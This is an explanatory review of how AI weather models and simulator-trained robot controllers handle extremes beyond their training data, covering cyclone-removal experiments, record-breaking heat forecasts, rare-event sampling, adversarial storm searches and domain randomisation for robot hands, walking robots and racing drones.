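Sun and colleagues trained 25 FourCastNet models from scratch, five on each of the five training sets, with different random starting values. Training each model took about a week on four graphics processors. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, meaning a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran each model from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, so each training set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

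Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day in 2023, shows the failure. Almost all forecasts from models trained on the full and randomly thinned sets reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models that had seen no strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. The 255 forecasts agreed on this, so their spread gave no warning of a stronger storm.

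The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the models predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill, then nearly stopped deepening the storm as it approached the 988 hPa limit of their tropical training data. When the storm was already past that limit at the start, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable and was about to fail.

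The random control rules out the simplest explanation, that the models failed because they had less data. The usual average error scores would not have revealed the failure, because the models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

The experiment deleted Categories 3 and 4 along with Category 5, so the models had to extrapolate from moderate storms to the most violent. It does not show whether a model trained on everything up to Category 4 could have managed the smaller step to Category 5. Sun and colleagues also tested only FourCastNet, because it took little enough compute to train 25 times. They infer that newer models probably share the weakness, since those models learn in much the same way.

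### Why low pressure elsewhere did not help

The models trained without strong tropical cyclones had still seen many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics regularly go that low. But those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour. Very low pressure comes with very strong wind in the tropics, but the link is loose in the middle latitudes, where low pressure often comes with light wind. A model that learns how all the variables change together therefore cannot simply apply the low pressures it saw in winter storms to tropical cyclones.

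Training on strong cyclones from other regions did help. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast strengthening for all 13 Pacific storms in the test, and for 3 of them they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly include each storm's location, and a model could have tied what it learned to that location.

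One might guess that the models fail because they have not learned the physics. Sun and colleagues checked one basic law. Well above the surface, the pull of low pressure towards a cyclone's centre almost exactly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, V the speed of the circling wind, *g* gravity and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5 metres for each kilometre outwards. ERA5 storms satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's storms do not satisfy it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the models trained on all the data do no better than those trained without strong cyclones. The models trained on all the data still forecast Category 5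 storms tolerably well, which suggests that forcing a model to satisfy the balance would not make up for missing examples.

In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing and place right five days ahead but predicted less rain than the training maximum.

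Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways GraphCast could have done this. In extrapolation, a model learns from weaker storms in the same place. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms elsewhere that had similar dynamics. Many such storms struck other parts of the Northern Hemisphere during the training years. The researchers also found that conditions from the Atlantic to the Pacific affect GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai, so the model can at least draw on distant information. They found no evidence of extrapolation. However, they did not retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, which would have shown whether it relied on them, and FuXi's failure shows that having suitable examples in the training data is not enough.

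A storm that is unprecedented in one city may therefore resemble storms from other places in a global model's training data. Coverage, as the term is used for simulators, has to be judged by the type of storm rather than its location.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The removal experiment tested one old model on one kind of weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, on every event in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, but a single heatwave covers many neighbouring points, so the number of independent events is far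 smaller.

On ordinary days in 2020, the AI models mostly beat HRES, the ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days of the forecast. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts for each place were loosely capped. They also forecast too few records. HRES showed both problems much less.

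Other researchers have since disputed how to interpret these results, because a single forecast means different things for different models. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 32 or 42 degrees. A model that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 37. If the record is 40, it will not forecast a new one, even though there is a 50% chance of one. HRES simulates one physically possible day, which might reach 42. On days when a record is broken, HRES will therefore often look better, even if both models represent the weather equally well.

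Scoring only the days when a record fell also favors a model that forecasts records too often, because its false alarms on other days aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues knew this, and HRES still did better when they selected cases by what the models had forecast. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then applied several scoring rules to the same forecasts for 2022. HRES tended to do better when they scored only observed records, while AI models generally did better under scores that also count false alarms. The AI models' errors were mainly misses, and those of HRES were mainly false alarms. Most of the gap in scores came from miscalibration, meaning that forecast values were systematically too high or too low, rather than from a failure to distinguish risky situations from safe ones. One of the rules, however, can penalize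 a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

If miscalibration is the main problem, a statistical correction should fix much of it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied one to each model, and GraphCast then beat HRES on every variable, type of record and forecast range in the comparison. This result measures potential performance, because the correction was fitted to the same data used for the test.

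### Newer models that forecast the odds

Forecasting centres issue ensembles, sets of perhaps 50 forecasts that together show the range of possible weather, to avoid relying on a single forecast. AI models can now produce ensembles too. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it into one possible future atmosphere, then repeats the process for each forecast in the ensemble. FGN, a later model, adds random variation inside the network and trains on a score that compares the whole spread of forecasts with what happened.

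In October 2026 Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared the operational versions of these two models with the ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They used the same 1979 to 2017 baseline for records. The AI ensembles won at every range up to five days, including on records:

| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, statistically corrected | GenCast | FGN |
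|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the physics ensemble in forecasting whether a record will fall, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every member of the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The middle column matters because most forecasting centres correct the raw output of their physics models before issuing it. Correction closed the gap in the share of records that the whole ensemble missed, but the ensemble's probabilities were still inaccurate. Records were broken about 1.5 times as often as the raw physics ensemble implied, while the corrected ensemble forecast too many. The probabilities from FGN and GenCast were close to the actual frequencies.

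These models learned from past weather, without extreme simulated scenarios or adversarial training, and they beat a physics simulator on heat beyond the local record. That counts against the claim that a model trained only on records cannot handle new conditions. However, the evidence covers only one year and one kind of extreme. Record heat in London may also be ordinary in Seville, so the models may have trained on similar temperatures from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues did not test heat beyond anything recorded on Earth in the training years. Their result also does not extend to longer ranges. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six AI models that give single forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead, and found that they generally caught fewer heat extremes than the ECMWF model, largely because their output was too smooth.

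For cyclones, AI models improve on physics-based forecasts in some respects but not others. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 with the physics-based ECMWF ensemble on 178 storms of hurricane strength. FGN put more probability near the storm's true position than the ECMWF ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in the first days of the forecast, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

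Some of that weakness may come from the training data rather than an inability to extrapolate. ERA5 understates the winds of tropical cyclones, and the AI models' storms resemble those in ERA5 even though the developers later tuned both models on a stronger reference. The models reproduce the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference. This is a looser test than the force balance that FourCastNet failed, since it checks only whether storms with lower pressure have stronger wind.

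Chalumeau and colleagues trained their models on decades of data that included strong cyclones, and the models forecast more of them. This does not overturn the experiment that removed such storms from the training data. Nobody has yet repeated that experiment with a probabilistic model, which would show whether the soft limit on forecast storm strength applies only to FourCastNet's generation of models or to AI weather models in general.

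### Steering a physics model towards rare heat

When the record contains no example of an extreme event, the example has to come from elsewhere. In a press release on the study by Zhang and colleagues, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists adding simulated extremes to the training data as one remedy. Giving rare cases more weight cannot help if the data contain none. A generator fitted to the same data cannot supply a mechanism the data lack, for the reasons given earlier, and Sun and colleagues note that such generators have not yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond their own training data. A physics model can produce them, because its equations hold for strong storms as well as weak ones, but it is slow, and studying a heatwave that comes once in 1,000 years requires simulating at least 10,000 years.

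Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduce the computation needed with a method called AI+RES, for "rare event sampling". To estimate how hot the first week of August could be, they start 400 runs of a physics model on 2 July. At set times during July, they pause the runs and score each one by how likely it seems to end in extreme heat. They duplicate the promising runs, end the poor ones, and continue the rest. The copies of a run have to differ very slightly, or they would all follow the same path.

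Duplication makes heatwaves far more common among the runs than in the simulated climate, so the method weights each run to correct for this. Suppose 40 of 400 runs look promising in mid-July, one in ten of those will end in a severe heatwave, and no other run will. Plain simulation gives four heatwaves, a rate of 1 per cent. If the algorithm instead ends the other 360 runs and replaces each promising one with ten copies, 40 of the 400 runs finish in a heatwave. Each copy has a tenth of the weight of an original run, so the estimate is still 1 per cent, but there are ten times as many heatwaves to study. The actual algorithm is less drastic and duplicates and ends runs repeatedly, with the odds of duplication depending on the score.

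The method depends on how each simulation is scored. The standard score is the current temperature, which works for a hot season because hot months tend to stay hot, but it is a poor guide to a single hot week two weeks away. Lancelin and colleagues instead use an AI emulator, a fast imitation of the physics model, trained on 100 years of that model's output. At each pause, they use the emulator to run a quick ensemble forecast from every simulation to the start of August and score the simulation by the result.

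To check the answers, they used PlaSim, a simplified climate model fast enough to simulate 50,000 separate summers without steering. The 400 steered runs gave accurate return periods (the average time between events of at least a given severity) of up to 50,000 years for heatwaves over France and the American Midwest. Four hundred ordinary runs were accurate only to about 50 years. Scoring runs by current temperature stopped working at about 100 years and wrongly suggested that heatwaves could get no worse. Steering reduced the computation needed for a once-in-10,000-year event more than a hundredfold, although for France the gain in the precision of the estimated probability peaked at 25-fold and fell to tenfold for the rarest events.

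Lancelin and colleagues also ran the emulator alone for 50,000 summers. It got both the average temperature and its variability wrong, so its return periods were inaccurate even for events that happen every ten years. It still guided the physics model well, because it only has to rank the runs. If it ranks them badly, the method wastes computing time, but the physics model still calculates how hot each summer gets.

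Emulators can produce extremes beyond those in their training data. In workshop slides from April 2026, *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues trained two emulators on 100 simulated years and compared their output with another 92,000. Both produced heat well beyond anything in training, with realistic weather patterns around it, but they misjudged how often it happens, partly because neither tracked soil moisture. After a simple correction for average and spread, they were more accurate than the standard statistical method for extrapolating extremes. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) also found that an emulator produced extremes outside the range of ERA5, though they doubt that it is ready for estimating real risks. Cyclones and heatwaves may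 differ in this respect. Sun and colleagues had allowed that a model might learn some kinds of extreme from weaker examples, though it could not do so for cyclones.

Lancelin and colleagues have so far shown only that the method can find heatwaves in PlaSim. They ran PlaSim with an unchanging climate and do not address how well its rare events match real ones. The University of Chicago, where several of them work, describes the study as a proof of concept and says the next step is to connect the method to a state-of-the-art model.

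### The claim that five examples are enough

After generating extreme events, researchers still have to train a forecasting model on them and test whether it can forecast real ones. According to a press release that Smart Cities Dive carried in April 2026, researchers from the same group found that "as few as five cases" of modelled extreme events can substantially improve a model's ability to predict gray swans. The release does not specify the model, the kind of event or how they measured the improvement.

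According to the press release, an article in SIAM News, a publication of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, summarises the findings. In that article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the cyclone-removal experiment and recommend combining AI models with rare-event sampling, but they do not give the figure of five. The closest thing to a primary source is *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, the abstract of a 2026 talk by Pedram Hassanzadeh at an American Physical Society meeting. It says that "just a few samples" from the physics model can be enough to retrain AI emulators to forecast gray swans accurately. The retraining uses transfer learning, in which a model already trained on ordinary weather is trained a little more on the new cases. The abstract gives no figures and names no storms.

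Other documents from the group are more cautious. The slides by Wikner and colleagues, also from April 2026, list retraining on generated extremes as a future step. The University of Chicago's account of AI+RES, from August, says the method could help produce data for training better models.

The group has published evidence on simulating rare events and on forecasting storms stronger than those in the training data, but from separate experiments. In the simplified climate model, it generated rare heatwaves with little computation and at the right frequencies. With real storms, it showed that FourCastNet fails on strong cyclones when its training data contains none, but it did not add simulated ones. A direct test would take the models that had seen no strong cyclones, retrain them on five simulated Category 5 storms, and run them on the same 20 real storms. A control would be retrained on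 five ordinary storms instead.

Training on simulated cyclones may not be easy in practice. Sun and colleagues point out that a synthetic cyclone has to sit inside a realistic map of the whole world's weather, or it may cause unphysical forecasts. PlaSim's grid cells are also nearly 3 degrees wide, far too large for the core of a hurricane. The result for one ocean basin lends the idea some support, since the models did learn about storms in one ocean from storms in another. But the models trained without the Western Pacific's strong storms still had thousands of snapshots of strong cyclones from other oceans, not five. Even complete success would not teach the model to extrapolate, because somebody would have to think of simulating each unseen kind of storm so that the model could train on it.

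### Searching for storms that never happened

AI+RES copies promising runs that arise by chance. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) instead choose a disaster and look for a change in the weather that would cause it. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022, and asked what small change in the weather two days earlier would have made it hit the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

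They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations of atmospheric motion and adds corrections learned from ERA5. Like a neural network, it is differentiable: the computer can work out how a small change to any starting value would alter the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal defined a loss with three parts:

J = (z − g)² + a · (mean squared change to the starting temperatures) + b · (mean squared jolt in the first hour)

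*z* is a measure of pressure at a chosen point off the mid-Atlantic coast two days later, and *g* is a target set extremely low, so the first part of J shrinks as a deep storm arrives there. The second part keeps the starting conditions close to the real ones, and the weight *a* sets how close. The third discourages starting conditions so unbalanced that the forecast changes abruptly at the start. The computer runs the forecast, calculates how each starting value affects J, adjusts them all slightly to lower J, and repeats this 1,000 times.

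Over roughly the first hundred rounds, the storm's forecast position moved from Nova Scotia towards the target, and after that the storm mostly grew stronger. The final storm turned sharply west, as Sandy had, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy and 976 for the unaltered forecast of Fiona. The most important changes were to a trough of low pressure west of the hurricane, rather than to the hurricane itself. The trough drew the storm in and merged with it. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of about the same size, and none of the resulting storms came close in position or strength. They found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

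This closely resembles the inner step of worst-case training, in which an opponent changes an input within set limits to do the most harm. Hakim and Agrawal use a penalty instead of a hard limit, but both searches follow the gradient because random changes almost never find the bad cases. However, the opponent looks for inputs on which the model is wrong, while the factory looks for inputs that lead to severe weather, and its results are useful only if the model is right about that weather.

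It is hard to guarantee that such a storm could really happen, because a search this thorough can find flaws in a simulator as easily as it finds realistic storms. The search used grid cells 2.8 degrees wide, which are too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core. This is why the unaltered forecast had Fiona at 976 hPa when the real storm was at about 930 to 935. Rerunning the altered starting conditions on a grid four times finer gave a slightly weaker storm of 929 hPa, which is reassuring, though even that grid is coarse for a hurricane. The trough also became about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured over Virginia at that time of year, so the scenario is at the edge of what has been observed.

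The method also doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. The storm's intensity depends largely on the weight *a*. Multiplying it by five gives a storm about as deep as Sandy, and setting it to zero gives one of 896 hPa. A planner designing a sea wall would want the odds, which AI+RES provides. The odds matter less for training a forecasting model, because worst-case training needs only a set of permitted conditions. Hakim and Agrawal list synthetic training data among the uses for their storms, but they tested only the search. Completing the adversarial loop would mean training a forecasting model on the storms it finds, then searching again for ones that the retrained model gets wrong.

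## Robots trained in randomised simulators

Robot researchers regularly train a controller in simulated worlds and then, unlike Hakim and Agrawal, test it on a real machine and count how often it succeeds. Robots suit this method because the laws of mechanics stay fixed and a failed attempt in simulation costs almost nothing. But a simulator only approximates those laws, real machines wear out, and their surroundings vary.

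### From the simulator to the machine

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-known attempts, OpenAI's project to teach a humanlike robot hand to solve the puzzle. The researchers first built the hand and cube in MuJoCo, a program that computes how objects move and press on one another. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and adjusted the simulation until the fingers moved alike. They matched the cube only roughly, because its inner friction and looseness are hard to measure.

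Next they chose what to vary, including friction, gravity, the cube's size and mass, the strength of the motors, slack in the joints and the delay between a command and the movement it causes. They also varied lighting, camera angles, materials and backgrounds for a separate network that estimates the cube's position from three cameras.

The researchers trained the control network by reinforcement learning. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to carry out each move. The network earned 5 points for completing a move, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and gained or lost a little as the cube moved closer to or further from its target position. Each attempt took place in a newly randomised simulation. Over several months, the network got about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The researchers then copied it onto the real hand and ran it without further training,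 which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

In a test of the camera network, the version trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulated images and by 129 degrees in real ones. A random guess would be wrong by about 126 degrees on average, so nothing the network had learned carried over to real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

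*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) reviews why simulators differ from real robots. Simulated motors usually respond at once and in proportion to the command, whereas real ones lag and have dead zones. Battery voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors just when a robot moves fastest. Manufacturers' control software contains hidden filters that no simulator includes. A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors and earn high scores with movements that would fail on a real robot.

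In this approach, engineers reduce the differences between the simulator and the real machine before randomising, often by measuring the machine. After trials on the real machine, they adjust the simulator and train again. Systems described as "trained entirely in simulation" therefore usually depend on some real data, which engineers used to choose the simulator's settings.

The review measures success with a performance gap:

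G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the average total reward that policy π earns in each world. The gap alone is a poor target, because a robot that never moves fails equally in both worlds and has a gap of zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the policy with the best one possible in reality, but this requires knowing how well the best policy would perform. Most researchers instead report how often the real robot succeeds.

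### Ranges that widen as the robot improves

Setting the ranges by hand is slow. Ranges that are too narrow leave out real-world conditions, while ranges that are too wide prevent the robot from earning enough reward to start learning. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice with a method called automatic domain randomisation.

Training starts in a single simulated world, with every setting at its measured value. Suppose the algorithm is later drawing the cube's width from between 5.6 and 5.8 centimetres. It runs some attempts with the width fixed at 5.8 and all the other settings drawn at random. If the network averages more successes than an upper threshold, the algorithm moves the limit out, perhaps to 5.9. If the network averages fewer than a lower threshold, the algorithm moves the limit back in. It adjusts the lower limit and the limits of every other setting in the same way, testing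 one randomly chosen limit at a time. By the end of training, the width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

The researchers summarise how wide the ranges have become with an entropy:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ)

where *d* is the number of settings. A rise of 0.1 in H means that the ranges are on average about 10 per cent wider.

They compared automatic and hand-set ranges on an easier task, turning a solid block in the hand to up to 50 requested orientations in a row. The simulated test used ranges much like the hand-set ones, which favoured the policy trained on those. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. The widths in the table are calculated from the reported entropies.

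| Training ranges | Average width (hand-set = 1) | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, a few days in | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, same training time as hand-set | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, longest run | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

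The fair comparison is between the hand-set policy and the automatic one that trained for the same time. They scored about the same in simulation, but on the real hand the automatic one made five times as many moves. The real score doubled between the last two rows, although their ranges differ by less than a tenth, so longer training or luck in ten trials probably explains part of the gain. Networks trained on the widest ranges from the start learned much more slowly than those whose ranges increased gradually.

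The theoretical guarantee weakens as the randomised ranges widen, but it assumes that reality already lies within them. No simulator exactly reproduces the contacts a robot hand makes, so the ranges may have to be widened before they include reality or something close to it.

### What the cube hand could do, and what disturbed it

OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gives a success rate of 60 per cent for cubes that need 15 face turns and 20 per cent for the hardest scrambles, which need 26. Each rate comes from ten trials, and two successes in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent. The cube in those trials had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the cameras had to supply the angles too, the hand completed the 15-turn sequence twice in ten trials and never completed the 26-turn sequence.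 The policy trained with hand-set randomisation ranges averaged fewer than two moves before it failed.

The announcement also states that the system can handle situations it did not encounter in training, "such as being prodded by a stuffed giraffe". The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, draped a blanket over it, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still performed several flips and turns under each disturbance. The researchers did not count successes, so it is unknown how much worse the hand performed.

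Some of these disturbances differed more from the training conditions than others. A rubber glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and training had varied both friction and finger size. Training had also applied random forces to the cube, so a poke from a toy giraffe resembles something the network had encountered thousands of times. Tying fingers together is a better test of how the network handles unfamiliar conditions, because it links joints that had always moved independently in training.

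Akkaya and colleagues believe the control network copes with varied conditions because it has a memory. No single way of moving the fingers works for both a small light cube in weak gravity and a large heavy one in strong gravity, so the network does best if it identifies the conditions it is in. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the network's memory halfway through a trial, the next flip was slower again and later ones recovered. They then trained a small second network on the contents of the first one's memory, and it predicted with over 80 per cent accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It did little better than chance for the cube's mass, perhaps because mass matters less to how the hand turns a face.

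As in Chen and colleagues' theory, the network uses its first moves to identify which environment it is in. The robot performs worse until it has done so, and OpenAI reports that the real hand was much more likely to fail during its first few flips and turns.

The hand did not fully adapt when the researchers disabled a random finger joint partway through a simulated trial. Failures jumped and then declined, but the hand never did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start, or as an undamaged one. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have become harder to update after settling on information from before the break. If so, a robot that adapts well to unfamiliar conditions may still adapt badly when conditions it has already adjusted to change.

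### Walking robots on mud and snow

ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, gave a clearer test of unfamiliar ground. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in *Science Robotics* on a controller that used sensors in the robot's joints and body but no cameras. They trained it on simulated hills, steps and stairs, all rigid, with a curriculum that kept choosing terrain neither too easy nor too hard for the robot's current ability.

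The researchers trained two networks. A teacher network had information that only a simulator can give, such as the exact shape of the ground, the friction under each foot and the forces pushing on the body. A student network then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only recent readings from the robot's own sensors, so it had to infer the teacher's extra information from how the robot's legs were moving. The student network controlled the real robot.

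The robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which the simulator contained. This is stronger evidence than the giraffe, because soft ground gives way under a foot and the ground in training never did. The controller had been trained on uneven ground, slippery ground and disturbing forces, and the new terrain may have had similar effects on the joints. To the robot's sensors, sinking into snow is much like stepping onto ground that is lower than expected, and mud is like a slippery slope that also drags on the leg.

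A robot that senses the ground only through its legs has to walk cautiously, because it detects a step only when it hits it. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues, from the same laboratory, added a map of the ground made by cameras or laser scanners. Such maps are often wrong outdoors, because snow and tall grass look like solid ground and reflections distort the sensor readings. The researchers therefore corrupted the simulated map during training, sometimes so badly that it was useless, and the network learned to rely on the robot's legs when they disagreed with the map. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre hike on a mountain in Switzerland in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people.

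Here the designers prepared the robot for perception failures in general by randomising how unreliable its map was. This one setting covered many causes, such as snow, grass and reflections, that they never had to simulate.

### A drone that raced champions

Racing drones fly so fast that small errors in a simulator matter a great deal. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions in 2022, and Elia Kaufmann and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2023. The drone carried its own camera and computer. Each race was three laps of a track about 75 metres long with seven gates.

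The researchers trained Swift's control network in simulation by reinforcement learning. They then corrected the simulator with data from real flights rather than relying on wide randomisation. They flew an early version on the real track for less than a minute in total while an external camera system recorded its exact position. From those flights they estimated how the position the drone calculated differed from its true position, and how its real acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction. They added both errors to the simulator and trained the network further. Aljalbout and colleagues call this kind of correction a learned residual model. It helps most when a simulator is wrong in a way that no choice of friction or mass could fix, as with the turbulent air around a fast drone.

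Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If Swift and its opponents were evenly matched, it would win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time, so the record alone is modest evidence that Swift is better. Stronger evidence is that Swift flew the fastest race of the event, half a second ahead of the best human time. It lost four races after colliding with its opponent, two after colliding with a gate, and four because it was slower.

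According to the paper, human pilots can often crash and keep flying if their drone still works, but the researchers had not trained Swift to recover from a crash. People can also cope with changes in lighting, whereas Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had when the researchers collected its training images. Swift therefore excelled on one track in one hall under known lighting. The correction from real flights improved the simulator for that setting but did not prepare the drone for any other.

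In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a championship in Abu Dhabi, first against other autonomous drones and then in knockout races against three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. It flew at up to 95.8 kilometres per hour with a single forward-facing camera, and its network sent commands straight to the motors. The organisers designed the track and chose the hardware, whereas the Zurich team had controlled both and raced in its own laboratory. The win is progress on the weakness that Swift's designers had named, though a racing hall with marked gates still covers only a narrow range of conditions.

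### An opponent that pushes the robot

Randomisation draws disturbances by chance. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017, in which a second network learns to apply the most damaging ones. With θ for the parameters of the robot's network and φ for those of its opponent, the training problem is

maximise over θ: min_φ E [ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, fₜ) ]

At each time step *t*, the robot is in state *s* and takes action *a*, while the opponent applies a force *f* to chosen parts of the robot's body. The robot receives reward *r* and the opponent receives −*r*. Their networks are trained in turn, each while the other is frozen.

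The reasoning is that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real robot's body is a kilogram heavier than the simulated one, gravity pulls it down with about 10 newtons more force than in the simulator, and a downward push of 10 newtons has nearly the same effect. An opponent that is allowed to push in any direction can therefore imitate errors that the designer never listed.

Pinto and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Policies trained against an opponent held up better than ordinary ones when the researchers later changed the robot's mass or friction. The ordinary policies had trained with no disturbances at all, so the results do not show that a trained opponent beats plain randomisation. The group's evidence from physical robots comes from an earlier grasping experiment, in which one robot tried to shake or snatch an object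 from another's grip. Robots trained this way picked up 82 per cent of new objects, against 68 per cent for those trained without an opponent.

In principle, a trained opponent should find rare weaknesses sooner than random pushes would. Suppose a hopping robot falls only when pushed from one particular direction out of eight, during one particular tenth of its stride. A random push has a one in 80 chance of hitting this weakness, while an opponent that has learned it can hit it every time. But the opponent needs limits, because a strong enough push topples any robot, and then neither network learns anything useful. The opponent can also exploit only what its designer lets it change, so one that can only apply forces will not expose the robot to mud on its camera lens.

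Akkaya and colleagues chose a compromise for the cube hand. Their opponent was a network with random parameters, redrawn for every attempt, that interfered with the hand's movements and pushed on the cube. Because it was never trained, it did not learn to target weaknesses, but its disturbances varied with the situation in ways that simple noise does not. Another compromise is to draw many random worlds and focus on those where the robot scores worst.

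Randomisation has the stronger record so far. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with a role in dexterous hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing, while the only method they describe under adversarial training is Pinto's. This may be partly because randomisation is easier to use, since it requires no second network and no delicate balance between opponents. A fair comparison would use the same computing time and range of forces for both methods, then test them on the same physical robot.

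### Which settings are worth varying

Most projects randomise everything at once, which hides what each setting contributes. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects separately in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. The researchers used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. For each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell, stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer, they trained it to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations. They then tested it on a physical two-armed robot, varying the table coverings, lighting, objects, clutter and positions.

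The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks. The simulated tests used variations that had not appeared in training.

| What training varied | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Clutter on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 46% | 34% |
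| All five | 53% | 38% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. This is probably because a robot misled about the height of the table reaches to the wrong place, while one that sees an odd colour may still reach correctly. The gains also overlap, because varying all five settings at once raised success by 31 percentage points, while the gains from varying each one separately add up to 48.

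Changing the settings during an attempt worked better than changing them between attempts. When the simulated camera jumped to a new position in every frame, real-world success was about 6 points higher on average than when the camera stayed fixed for each attempt. The training helped despite being physically unrealistic, or perhaps because of it, which gives some support for making simulations "wild".

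The simulated tests always overstated the robot's ability, but all ten combinations tested ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real trials. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement makes a simulator useful for development, since engineers can choose between designs without running each one on a robot.

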